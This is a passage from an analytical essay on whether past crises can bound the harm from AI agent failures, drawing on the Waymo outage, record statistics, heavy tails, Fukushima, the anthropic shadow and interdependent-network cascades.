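and cascades stay small. Now suppose that agents take over the work and the few remaining staff catch only seven in ten. *R* becomes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and a cascade can spread through the whole system. The agents need not make any more mistakes than people did for this to happen. An analyst with the office's past records could measure the 0.5 but would have no way to tell how much of it depended on the staff. Stationarity, on which any probabilistic bound depends, would fail without any warning in the data.

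The remaining staff may also become less able to help. Cook argues that people learn to recognise danger through close contact with failure, and that organisations must keep training replacements as experts leave. If agents handle the routine work, experienced staff lose practice and new staff never get it, yet both would have to take over in the rare, difficult cases that require the most skill. Cook adds that new technology often removes small, frequent failures and introduces rare, much larger ones. Engineers may change the system several times before the first large failure, which makes the danger hard to see in advance.

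However, removing people also removes their errors and the harmful ways they adapt. An agent might not sell shares out of fear, although a frightened owner could tell it to sell. Agents might also catch one another's mistakes, which experiments have begun to test. Because people were involved in past crises, the record of those crises cannot settle whether automated systems will fail more badly.

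### A power cut in San Francisco

A defender of the bound can answer that people will still surround the system, that engineers can build agents to stop or call for help, and that one software update can correct a million agents at once. An incident in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested all three answers. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, some in the middle of junctions.

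Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that they can go. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage but sent so many requests that a backlog formed and replies slowed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

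People outside the company stepped in but had little direct control. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the streets, and the company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A human taxi driver could have pulled over for a fire engine without a phone call. Waymo told regulators that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. City officials and the company later agreed that they relied too much on first responders to move the cars, according to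 the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

The cars also stopped and called for help, as their designers intended. This works well when problems arise one at a time. For example, if each car in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once every ten hours of driving, and each request takes remote staff two minutes, four people can answer 120 requests an hour, which is enough for the 100 that arrive. If a power cut makes each car request help after every 20 minutes of driving, the same four people can keep only about 40 cars moving at any time, while the rest wait. An agent can also do harm by stopping, as when a car stops in a junction and blocks everyone behind it.

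The software update is a better answer. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager saying that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars no longer need to contact remote staff at junctions where the traffic lights are out. No city could retrain all its human drivers that quickly. If every failure led to a fix like this, fleets of agents could become safer much faster than people do.

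But an update of this kind prevents only repeat failures, and an upper bound on harm also has to cover the first one. A mistaken update would reach every car as quickly as a good one. Waymo also controlled its whole fleet, whereas many emergent agent failures would involve agents from many firms, each able to update only its own.

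## What the largest recorded event says about the next one

Past losses were smaller because grids split apart, buyers returned and shoppers stayed at home, so the record already includes the effect of these limits. If the same limits still apply, the record should be a fair guide to future losses, and a defender of the upper-bound argument might use the largest recorded loss as the bound. Probability theory shows how often a later loss would exceed it.

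### The record rule

Suppose that *m* crises have happened, that *n* more will happen, and that each is an independent draw from the same process. The process does not favour early events or late ones, so each of the *m* + *n* events has the same chance of being the largest. The largest is therefore one of the future events with probability

*n* / (*m* + *n*),

which is the chance that the old record falls. As *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows, the underlying result holds for any distribution of sizes.

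With 20 past crises and 20 future ones, there is a 50% chance (20/40) that at least one future crisis will exceed a bound set at the worst past one. The chance that the next crisis will exceed it is only 1/21, or about 5%.

Laeven and Valencia's database lists 164 banking crises in 56 years. At that rate, about 29 more will begin in the next ten years, and the chance that one of them costs more than the record, Kuwait's 143.4% of a year's output, is 29/(164 + 29), or 15%. This figure is rough because banking crises come in waves and so are not independent.

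The rule depends on the number of events, not the number of years. If AI agents made crises five times as frequent but no more severe, the next 20 crises, which have even odds of breaking the old record, would occur in a fifth of the time.

### How far a new record exceeds the old one

A new record matters little if it barely exceeds the old one. Human heights roughly follow a bell curve, so the next tallest person will probably beat the record by a few centimetres at most. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

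Clauset's imaginary heights follow a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. If an event has already exceeded the old record *M*, the chance that it is at least *k* times as large is

(*kM*)^(−*a*) / *M*^(−*a*) = *k*^(−*a*).

At *a* = 1.5, the chance that a record-breaking event is at least ten times the old record is 10^(−1.5), or about 3%. On average, a record-breaking event is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the old record, which is 3 times in this case. If *a* is 1 or less, this average is infinite, because increasingly rare and large events add to it without limit.

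A defender can use these results to build an honest probabilistic bound. Setting the bound at *k* times the old record has nearly the same effect as having a past record *k*^*a* times as long, so the chance that any of the next *n* events exceeds it is about

*n* / (*n* + *m* × *k*^*a*).

With 20 past events, 20 future ones and a tail exponent *a* of 1.5, a bound set at the largest past event has a 50% chance of being exceeded. Cutting that chance to 5% requires a bound about seven times higher.

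The exponent therefore matters a lot, and researchers have measured it most carefully for wars. Wars are a poor match for emergent failures because people plan them, but they have a long record of very unequal losses. Clauset estimates an *a* of 0.53 for deaths in battle (he reports 1.53, the exponent of the density, which is larger by one). Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, find about 0.65 for all deaths in armed conflicts over two thousand years. Steinhardt's finding that a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as likely corresponds to an *a* of 1.

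| Exponent *a* | Source | Chance that a record-breaker is at least ten times the old record | Median ratio to the old record | Mean ratio | Multiple of the old record needed for a 5% risk (20 past events, 20 future) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Illustration | 1% | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | Illustration | 3% | 1.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | Steinhardt, disasters of all kinds | 10% | 2 | Infinite | 19 |
| 0.65 | Cirillo and Taleb, armed conflicts | 22% | 2.9 | Infinite | About 90 |
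| 0.53 | Clauset, interstate wars | 30% | 3.7 | Infinite | About 260 |

The last two multiples would put the bound in the billions of deaths, where the power law must break down because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. The median column is more encouraging for the defender, because even under the heaviest tail, half of all record-breaking events are less than four times the old record.

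Few AI agent failures have happened, and nobody has a comparable exponent for them. Anyone who quotes a probabilistic bound on their harm is therefore choosing a row of this table by analogy.

### Why averages from the record are too low

If a kind of accident usually costs 1 but costs 1,000 one time in a hundred, its true average cost is (99 × 1 + 1,000)/100, or about 11. Someone who has seen 20 of these accidents has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of having seen only small ones. An observer who has seen only small ones would estimate both the average and the maximum at 1, which is an eleventh of the true average and a thousandth of the true maximum. Short records generally lead to underestimates when losses are heavy-tailed, because much of the average comes from rare events that the record probably lacks.

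Cirillo and Taleb tried to correct for this in the history of war. They collected 565 conflicts since the first century that killed at least 3,000 people, and scaled the death tolls to today's population. The tail they fitted was so heavy that it implied an infinite average, which is impossible. They therefore capped deaths at the world's population, then 7.2 billion, and stretched the scale of deaths so that the cap lay at infinity, which hardly changes the size of any recorded war. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale and converted the result back to get a finite average, which they call the shadow mean.

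For conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 17.7 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is between 1.85 and 2.88 times the recorded average. A chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) on the same question puts the true average at three or more times the recorded one.

Estimates of the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb found that the tail stayed about as heavy when they drew tolls at random from such ranges, and when they separately deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. A harder problem is that the extra deaths in the shadow mean come from wars larger than any on record, so the result depends on the fitted curve continuing past the largest recorded war. Cirillo and Taleb also count China's Three Kingdoms period as one conflict that killed 19%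 of humanity, a far larger share than Steinhardt gives for any war. They warn that historians' habit of merging many campaigns under one name can make the distant past look more violent than it was.

Clauset used a shorter but more reliable record of 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000 to 16.6 million in the Second World War. New wars began at random, about one every 1.91 years, and the power law fits the 51 wars with more than 7,000 battle deaths. Clauset calculates that, if nothing changes, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century.

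The record rule gives a similar but lower figure. About 52 wars would begin in a century, and 52/(95 + 52) is 35%. The figure is lower because the rule allows for the possibility that the Second World War was unusually large for its period, whereas Clauset's simulation treats the frequency of such wars as known.

### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

A long record can support a real bound. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, ask how high the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could be. If that chance is a constant *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly chance were 1 in 14,000, the probability of lasting that long would be

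*e*^(−200,000/14,000) = *e*^(−14.3) ≈ 0.0000006,

or about 1 in 1.6 million. Survival on those terms would be an astonishing piece of luck, so the true chance is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the probability of surviving is 10%, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold that tighter bound with only modest confidence. Both results give the chance of surviving at an assumed rate, which is different from the chance that the rate is that high. Turning one into the other requires a prior opinion about the rate, but hardly any reasonable opinion would withstand odds of a million to one.

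This bound works where a bound on the size of crises does not, because it needs only one fact from a 200,000-year record, that humans did not go extinct. It doesn't require guessing the shape of a tail. It also assumes only that natural dangers are no worse for us than they were for our ancestors. Other evidence is consistent with the bound. Fossil estimates put the typical mammal's chance of extinction at no more than about 2 in a million a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Only survivors can make the calculation, but correcting for this changes the bound little in most of the models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider plausible.

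Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial general intelligence from their bound because people lived without them for almost all of the 200,000 years. They suspect that these risks are larger than the natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of those odds would make the risk for that year about 1 in 3,000, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious limit for natural causes.

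The same arithmetic rules out little when the record is short. At the 10% standard, the 81 years since 1945 rule out only a yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war above about 1 in 35. If AI agents had been in wide use for three years, a 30% yearly chance of extinction would still have left a 34% chance (0.7³) of surviving those years. Three years of survival would therefore be almost no evidence either way, and the example is no reason to think the yearly chance is anywhere near 30%.

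The bound on natural risk also applies only to extinction. A plague that killed a quarter of all people every few centuries would be consistent with humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

### The design height at Fukushima Daiichi

The engineers who designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in the 1960s relied on the largest event in their local records, much as the upper-bound argument does. There was no clear guideline on tsunamis at the time, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by TEPCO, the company that ran the station. The designers set the design height at 3.122 metres above a local reference level. This was the highest tide level recorded at Onahama, a port 50 kilometres to the south, during the tsunami that followed the Chilean earthquake of 1960. They put the seawater pumps at 4 metres and the reactor buildings at 10 or 13 metres.

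On 11 March 2011, an offshore earthquake sent a 13.1-metre tsunami to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, more than four times the height the plant was designed to withstand. The water reached 15.5 metres on the site. Three reactors melted down, and at one point more than 160,000 people had left their homes.

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, criticises the designers for using only a few hundred years of historical records. Those records contained no large earthquake in the stretch of seabed off Fukushima, so the designers left that stretch out of their calculations. Further north, past tsunamis had reached about 38 metres. The agency says the designers should have allowed for extreme events that typically recur about once in 10,000 years.

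If tsunamis arrive at a steady rate, then by the record rule the largest tsunami in a complete 300-year record has a 40/(300 + 40), or 12%, chance of being exceeded during the 40 years that a plant might run. The chance of a once-in-10,000-years event in the same period is 0.4%.

TEPCO raised its tsunami estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and raised the pump motors to match. The method still left out the seabed opposite the plant. In a 2008 trial calculation, TEPCO modelled an earthquake off Fukushima like the one that had struck further north in 1896, and got a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The company asked for further study before building any defences, partly because there was no historical record of an earthquake that large off Fukushima. A government disaster council had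 rejected the same scenario in 2007 on similar grounds.

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO and the government should have been better prepared. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* reports that a district court found in 2018 that better precautions could have prevented the disaster, but the Supreme Court decided in 2022 that nobody could have foreseen or prevented a tsunami that high. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court cleared four former executives of a ¥13 trillion damages order for a similar reason, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. These rulings concern one particular tsunami, and predicting its height was much harder than predicting that some tsunami might be higher than any in a few centuries of records.

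At the Onagawa nuclear plant, 120 kilometres to the north, designers used the same historical approach in 1970 and estimated a tsunami height of only 2 to 3 metres, but they built the main plant at 14.8 metres. That margin protected the plant in 2011, when the tsunami reached 13.8 metres there and the reactors shut down safely.

Longer records help too. Sand and mud left by a tsunami in the year 869 gave researchers evidence that written tide records lacked, and a trial calculation based on that event put the tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi at about 9 metres. That was still too low, but nearly three times the design height. AI agents have no comparable older history to study.

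### When the process itself changes

All of these calculations, apart from the criticism of Fukushima's missing earthquakes, depend on stationarity, the assumption that future events come from the same process as past ones. Counting record-setting events is a simple way to test this assumption. In a stationary process, the first event is always a record, the second has a 1/2 probability of being one, the third has a 1/3 probability, and so on. Among 565 events, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/565, or about seven. Cirillo and Taleb found that their list of conflicts fits this pattern reasonably well.

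Clauset's findings are the best evidence for assuming stationarity. Population, the number of states, trade and weapons all changed enormously between 1823 and 2003, yet the sizes and timing of wars look like draws from one unchanging process. Clauset calls this a mystery and suggests that falling risks in some regions may have offset rising risks in others. If war, which is so sensitive to technology, could follow a stable process through the arrival of aircraft and nuclear weapons, the arrival of AI agents need not change the odds of a systemic crisis either.

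Such tests miss large changes. There were 19 large wars, those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, between 1823 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war stayed constant, and 62% of them contained a 64-year stretch at least as peaceful as the second period. Many people see that period as a lasting change for the better, but he estimates that the quiet would have to last about another century to be good evidence of one. An increase in risk could also go undetected for decades, especially if it mainly affected the largest and rarest events.

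In a stationary process, each new event is less likely to break the record than the one before. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) shows that with a steady upward drift, this chance settles at a constant level. For a common family of heavy-tailed distributions with tail exponent *a*, if sizes grow by a fraction *g* from one event to the next, that level is 1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*a*). If each crisis tends to be 10% larger than the last and *a* is 1.5, every new crisis has about a 13% chance of setting a record, however many came before. After 20 crises, the next 20 would set about 2.7 records on average, compared with 0.7 in a stationary process.

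Drift can also run toward smaller events. If each event tends to be smaller than the last, the largest past event may well never be exceeded. Famines may be an example, since relief and transport have improved. AI agent failures could follow the same pattern if operators fix each flaw across a whole fleet as soon as it causes harm, as Waymo tried to do after the power cut in San Francisco.

Whether the worst failures of AI agents become more or less harmful over time depends on whether fixes arrive faster than exposure grows. Companies are giving agents more tasks, more access and more links to one another, so the same fault can reach further each year. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar point about war. A conflict in ancient Italy could not touch anyone in Australia, while a modern one could draw in the whole world, so the largest possible war has grown even if wars are no more frequent. Data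 on crises from before agents were common give almost no information about whether fixes or exposure will grow faster, and a forecaster who relied on new record-breaking crises to find out would have to wait until the record had been broken several times.

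## Whether survivorship distorts the historical record

The calculations so far have assumed that the list of past disasters is complete. It may be incomplete for two reasons. The first is the anthropic shadow, which hides any catastrophe that would have left no observers. The second is ordinary survivorship bias, which arises because states and markets that collapse often stop keeping records. The anthropic shadow concerns disasters that could have ended humanity. Survivorship bias matters more for a bound drawn from past systemic crises, because missing records can hide a crash or a famine.

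### Disasters that would have left no witnesses

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrated the anthropic shadow with a supervolcano. Toba, in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago and, on one speculative hypothesis, reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Suppose that such an eruption occurs in a given period with probability *p*, and that humanity survives it with probability *q*. People are still alive at the end of the period if there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − *p*, or if they survived one, which has probability *pq*. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is therefore

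*pq* / (1 − *p* + *pq*).

Suppose an eruption occurs in any given period with probability *p*, and people survive it with probability *q*. Survivors will then find eruptions in a fraction *pq*/(1 − *p* + *pq*) of past periods, which is smaller than *p* whenever eruptions can be fatal. If *p* and *q* are both 0.1, that fraction is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%, although the true rate is 10%. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that risk estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate disasters that can wipe out the observers. If nobody ever survives an eruption, the survivors' record contains none, whatever the true rate. For such events, the paper said we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

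The size of the supposed error depends on how deadly the event is. If the event's probability *p* is 0.1, the true rate is 9.1 times the rate survivors observe when *q*, their chance of surviving it, is 0.1. The true rate is 1.9 times the observed rate when *q* is 0.5, and about 1% higher when *q* is 0.99. Famines, banking crises and blackouts leave most people alive, so the anthropic shadow barely affects their historical record.

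Selection can also make catastrophes look more common than they are. An asteroid 10 to 20 kilometres wide struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and caused a mass extinction. Ćirković argues that a much larger or much smaller impact would have prevented humans from evolving, so humans who study their past will find an impact of about the right size. He concludes that astronomers have to look beyond the Earth's history to learn how often catastrophes strike planets like it. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for example, seems to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun, although Tau Ceti is about twice as old.

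The idea has spread beyond astronomy. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses it to answer people who dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions of doom failed. Only people in a world that did not end can notice that such a prediction was wrong, so on this view the past failures are very weak evidence against the warnings about AI.

### Survival as evidence of a low rate

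If *p* and *q* are both 0.1, humanity survives each period with probability 0.91 and 100 periods with probability 0.91¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 12,500. People who have survived 100 periods should therefore doubt that the rate is near 10%.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the argument for an anthropic shadow goes wrong by neglecting this evidence. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) describes an imaginary man called Jack, who belongs to a late generation on a planet with supervolcanoes. Jack knows *q* and wants to estimate *p* from the geological record. Suppose he belongs to generation 100, *q* is 0.1, and he finds traces of exactly one eruption. The table compares two possible rates.

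| Chance of an eruption per generation | Chance of surviving 100 generations | Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00008 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.037 |

Jack's survival and the record of one eruption together favour a true rate of 1% over 10% by about 1,250 to 1. Survival is about 5,000 times as likely at the lower rate, while a record of one eruption is about four times as likely among survivors at the higher rate. The case for the anthropic shadow rests entirely on the second comparison, shown in the third column.

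Jack would get exactly the same ratio if the eruptions were harmless. A particular history of *n* generations with *k* eruptions, all of them survived, has probability

(*pq*)^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) = *q*^*k* × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*).

The factor *q*^*k* is the same for every value of *p*, so it doesn't affect how Jack compares eruption rates. The rest of the expression is the probability that a coin with bias *p* lands heads *k* times in a particular sequence of *n* flips. So Jack should estimate the eruption rate as he would the bias of a coin, and one eruption in 100 generations suggests a rate of about 1%.

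This is compatible with the 1.1% that Ćirković's formula gives. Someone who knew that the rate was 10% should expect survivors to find about one eruption in 100 periods. But survivors who find one eruption shouldn't infer that the rate is 10%, because hardly any planets with that rate have survivors. Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect, the error a doctor makes by relying on a test result without considering how common the disease is.

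The argument also holds if every eruption is fatal. Jack could then be sure without looking that the record contained none, and Thomas compares him to someone who has watched a coin land tails every time. If the chance of an eruption were 3% per generation, Jack's ancestors would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting 100 generations, so he can be fairly confident that the chance is lower. For the same reason, the bound from 200,000 years of human survival needs no correction for the anthropic shadow.

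### Whether people can count their own survival as evidence

Our survival may be evidence that the danger was small, though many people resist this inference because nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas considers an analogy that seems to support them. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, so the lack of small fish in her catch is no evidence that the pond has none. But if Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone cannot settle what she should believe.

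In the main argument, Thomas compares Jack with Jill, who lives on Mars, where no volcanoes threaten her. Jill studies the Earth and could have found it lifeless, so she has no reason to discount its long survival and should estimate the eruption rate from the record in the ordinary way. Jack can know everything Jill knows about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no way for that to bear on how often volcanoes erupt.

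Thomas also explains why the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias is misleading. In his example, David finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because David chose people who were already 100. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be some evidence that the diet helped. Thomas doesn't claim that Jack's position exactly matches either case, so he relies on the comparison with Jill.

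A defender of the anthropic shadow could say that humanity is more like the centenarians. If life arose on many planets and survived on only a few, the inhabitants of those few would all find long, safe histories, however dangerous planets usually are.

Most replies to Thomas have appeared in online discussions. Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shares the paper's title, found the argument persuasive. The comments on the post include two serious attempts to answer it. Will Howard imagined a game in which a player draws balls from a jar and loses on drawing a red one. After many draws, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of losing. Every player who gets that far has seen no red balls, so all of them, even those with dangerous jars, would conclude that their jar is safe and draw again. Howard thought this showed that survivors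 should distrust their evidence.

He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Suppose half of the jars contain 1% red balls and the other half 20%. After 20 draws, 82% of the players with safe jars are still playing, compared with 1.2% of those with dangerous jars. About 98.6% of the remaining players therefore have safe jars, and the average survivor's risk on the next draw is about 1.3%, far below the fixed 10%. Some survivors have dangerous jars, but too few to make drawing again a bad policy.

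Lukas Finnveden's comment considers the possibility of many planets. The argument depends on a disputed rule that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever exists. Finnveden's example has two inhabited planets, and the chance of a catastrophe between one period and the next is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. For someone alive in the second period, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 36%. Under the disputed rule it falls only to 39%, so survival is still evidence against that hypothesis, but slightly weaker evidence.

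Finnveden thinks the rule is unreasonable in any case. For survival to provide no evidence at all, people would have to regard themselves as a random pick only from those who live at the same stage of their civilisation's history, which he calls a "wild" choice. This choice also matches the centenarian example, since it selects people by how long their planets have lasted. It is permissible, but the case for the anthropic shadow then rests on an assumption that few people have defended. Burock (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, arguing that the logic of selection is not specific to observers and applies to any set of things that an uncertain process has selected.

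Someone who rejects Thomas's argument can use evidence that avoids the selection effect. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried this for cosmic events that would destroy planets. They reasoned that if such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because those had more time to produce life before being destroyed. The Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. At 95% confidence, this implies an average gap of at least 2.5 billion years between such events. Thomas treats survival as ordinary evidence and gets a minimum of about 4.5 billion years from the same model. In this case, the dispute over the anthropic shadow changes the minimum by less than a factor of two.

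### States and markets that stopped keeping records

Thomas's argument assumes that Jack can read the geological record in full. If only half of harmless eruptions left a trace, he would estimate half their true rate, and knowing that he had survived would not correct the error. Human records of crises are much less reliable than geological ones, because the people who keep them are often among the casualties.

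Survivorship bias is easiest to see in financial data. Suppose an economist wants to know the worst loss shareholders have ever suffered, and collects prices from the twenty stock exchanges with the longest unbroken records. The worst fall among them might be 85%. But some exchanges that were open a century ago closed for good, and their shareholders lost everything, as happened in Russia after the 1917 revolution. The economist's sample leaves these out because it includes only exchanges that survived. The remedy is to choose exchanges by their condition at the start of the period and follow all of them, including those that failed.

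National accounts have a similar weakness, as the absence of Russia and China from Barro and Ursúa's record shows. Such gaps can have little effect on an average and still matter for a bound. Suppose their record of 152 falls in output had omitted three more of 60% each. Including them would raise the mean fall only from 20.7% to about 21.5%, but would raise the number of falls of at least 40% from 14 to 17. A probabilistic bound based on the original 14 would therefore be about a fifth too low.

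Missing records also make a heavy tail look lighter if larger disasters are less likely to leave records. Suppose disasters follow a power law with exponent *a*, and the chance that a record survives is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is the size of the disaster. The recorded disasters then follow a power law with exponent *a* + *b*. If *b* is 0.5, a disaster 100 times as large is a tenth as likely to leave a record, and an analyst would measure an exponent of 1.5 when the true one is 1. With 20 past events and 20 future ones, to keep the risk of a future event exceeding the bound at 5%, the analyst would set it at seven times the largest recorded event, when the true exponent requires 19 times. The largest past event might also be missing from the record.

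Nobody has measured *b*, and it could well be negative, because small disasters also disappear from history. A famine that killed a few thousand people in the fourteenth century may have left no trace, while the Black Death left chronicles and mass graves. In that case the record would exaggerate the share of large disasters, and a bound based on it would be conservative. Cirillo and Taleb's test of deleting some larger conflicts is reassuring if the missing conflicts resemble the ones that remain, but it cannot rule out the possibility that the largest conflicts are the most likely to be missing.

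The bias is probably worse for output than for deaths. A collapsing government may stop collecting statistics, whereas survivors and neighbours tend to remember a mass death even when nobody counted it. The main problem with historical death tolls is therefore their accuracy, as the wide ranges of estimates for Bengal and for China's famine of 1959–61 show. Output data can also survive a collapse, since Barro and Ursúa have figures for Germany in the Second World War, which ended with the collapse of the German state.

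A defender of the upper-bound argument can raise the bound to allow for unrecorded crises, but it is hard to know by how much. Physical evidence sometimes helps, as the sand left in Japan by the tsunami of 869 did, but a stock exchange closure leaves no such evidence.

### New hazards and old records

Even a complete record would support Thomas's conclusion only if the eruption rate stayed the same (the assumption of stationarity). Suppose Jack's generation begins to drill into magma chambers, which adds a chance *r* of a fatal eruption in each generation from then on. The hundred earlier generations never drilled, so their survival was equally likely whatever the value of *r* and is no evidence about it. If *r* were 5%, the next ten generations would have only a 60% chance of surviving.

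Thomas distinguishes asteroids, which have left a long geological record, from new kinds of catastrophe that social or technological change might cause, for which we have little evidence. Failures among large populations of AI agents belong to the second group. A defender of the upper bound can use Thomas's result to reject the claim that history is worthless as evidence because only survivors can read it, but not to justify applying the rate of past crises to new systems.

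The same distinction gives a better reason to discount failed prophecies of doom. Those failures are some evidence about the prophets and their methods but little evidence about AI, because a preacher's reading of scripture and a forecast about software concern different processes. This would be true even if someone could have survived the end of the world to record it.

After the drilling began, Jack's record could still show how much damage to expect from each eruption, though not how many eruptions to expect, if those caused by drilling spread ash and cooled the climate much as natural ones do. Past crises could similarly help estimate the harm from each AI agent failure, but not the number of failures, provided that these failures spread through banks, power grids and food supplies as earlier ones did.

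## Models of cascades between connected networks

How closely AI agents tie banks, power grids and food supplies to one another may affect whether agent failures would spread as past crises did. Network scientists study such ties with models of interdependent networks, such as power and communications, in which a failure in one network disables parts of another. Some of these models predict that ties between networks make total collapse far more likely, and others predict the opposite.

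### Percolation in a single network

A network consists of nodes, such as power stations, and the links between them. Percolation theory describes what happens when a network loses a share of its nodes at random. If enough nodes remain, many of them still belong to one large connected part, called the giant component; otherwise, the network breaks into small fragments. The models treat a node as working only if it belongs to the giant component.

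In the simplest case, the links join nodes at random and each node has *k* links on average. Let *p* be the share of nodes left after the removal, and *S* the share of all the original nodes that belong to the giant component. A node belongs to it if the node survived the removal and at least one of its links leads there. The chance that no link does is *e*^(−*kS*), so

*S* = *p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kS*)).

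When *S* is small, the right-hand side is close to *pkS*, so a giant component can exist only if *pk* is greater than 1, meaning that each node has, on average, more than one surviving neighbour. This is the same threshold as a branching factor of 1. If *k* is 4, the giant component shrinks smoothly as nodes are lost and disappears when the loss reaches 75%.

### Two networks that need each other

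*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) extends this reasoning to a pair of networks. Its model has power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need the stations' electricity. Each station is paired with one computer, and if either stops, so does the other. The links within each network are random, so the computers paired with two linked stations are usually not linked to each other.

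The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random, which stops the computers paired with them. Some of the remaining stations lose their connection to the giant component of the power network, so they and their computers stop too. Losing those computers breaks up the computer network, which cuts off more computers and stops their stations. The failures pass back and forth until the surviving nodes form a connected group in both networks.

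To belong to that group, a node needs a link to it in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other. The condition in brackets therefore has to hold twice:

*S* = *p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kS*))².

When *S* is small, the right-hand side is now close to *pk*²*S*², which is much smaller than *S*. A small surviving group therefore can't sustain itself, because hardly any of its members would have the two links they need. So the group can't shrink gradually to nothing, as it does in a single network, and instead collapses abruptly while it is still large.

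Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that *p* must be at least 2.4554/*k* for the pair, compared with 1/*k* for a single network. The table applies both formulas to very large networks with *k* = 4.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, pair of networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
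| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who had seen only shocks of up to 30% would have little reason to expect a shock of 39% to stop everything. This is a problem for the upper-bound argument, because the worst event on record is little help in predicting the next one if a threshold lies between them.

The collapse can also appear to be ending and then speed up again. After a shock of 39%, the first five stages leave 54%, 45%, 41%, 39% and 37% of nodes working. By the time about 31% are left, each stage removes less than half a percentage point, but the losses then grow until no nodes work. In the 2009 preprint of the paper, simulated pairs of networks just below the threshold lingered at this plateau. Some then settled there and others collapsed completely after the same initial shock.

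Highly connected nodes, or hubs, make a single network more resistant to random failures, because such failures seldom hit a hub. Buldyrev and colleagues find that hubs make a pair of interdependent networks less resistant, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

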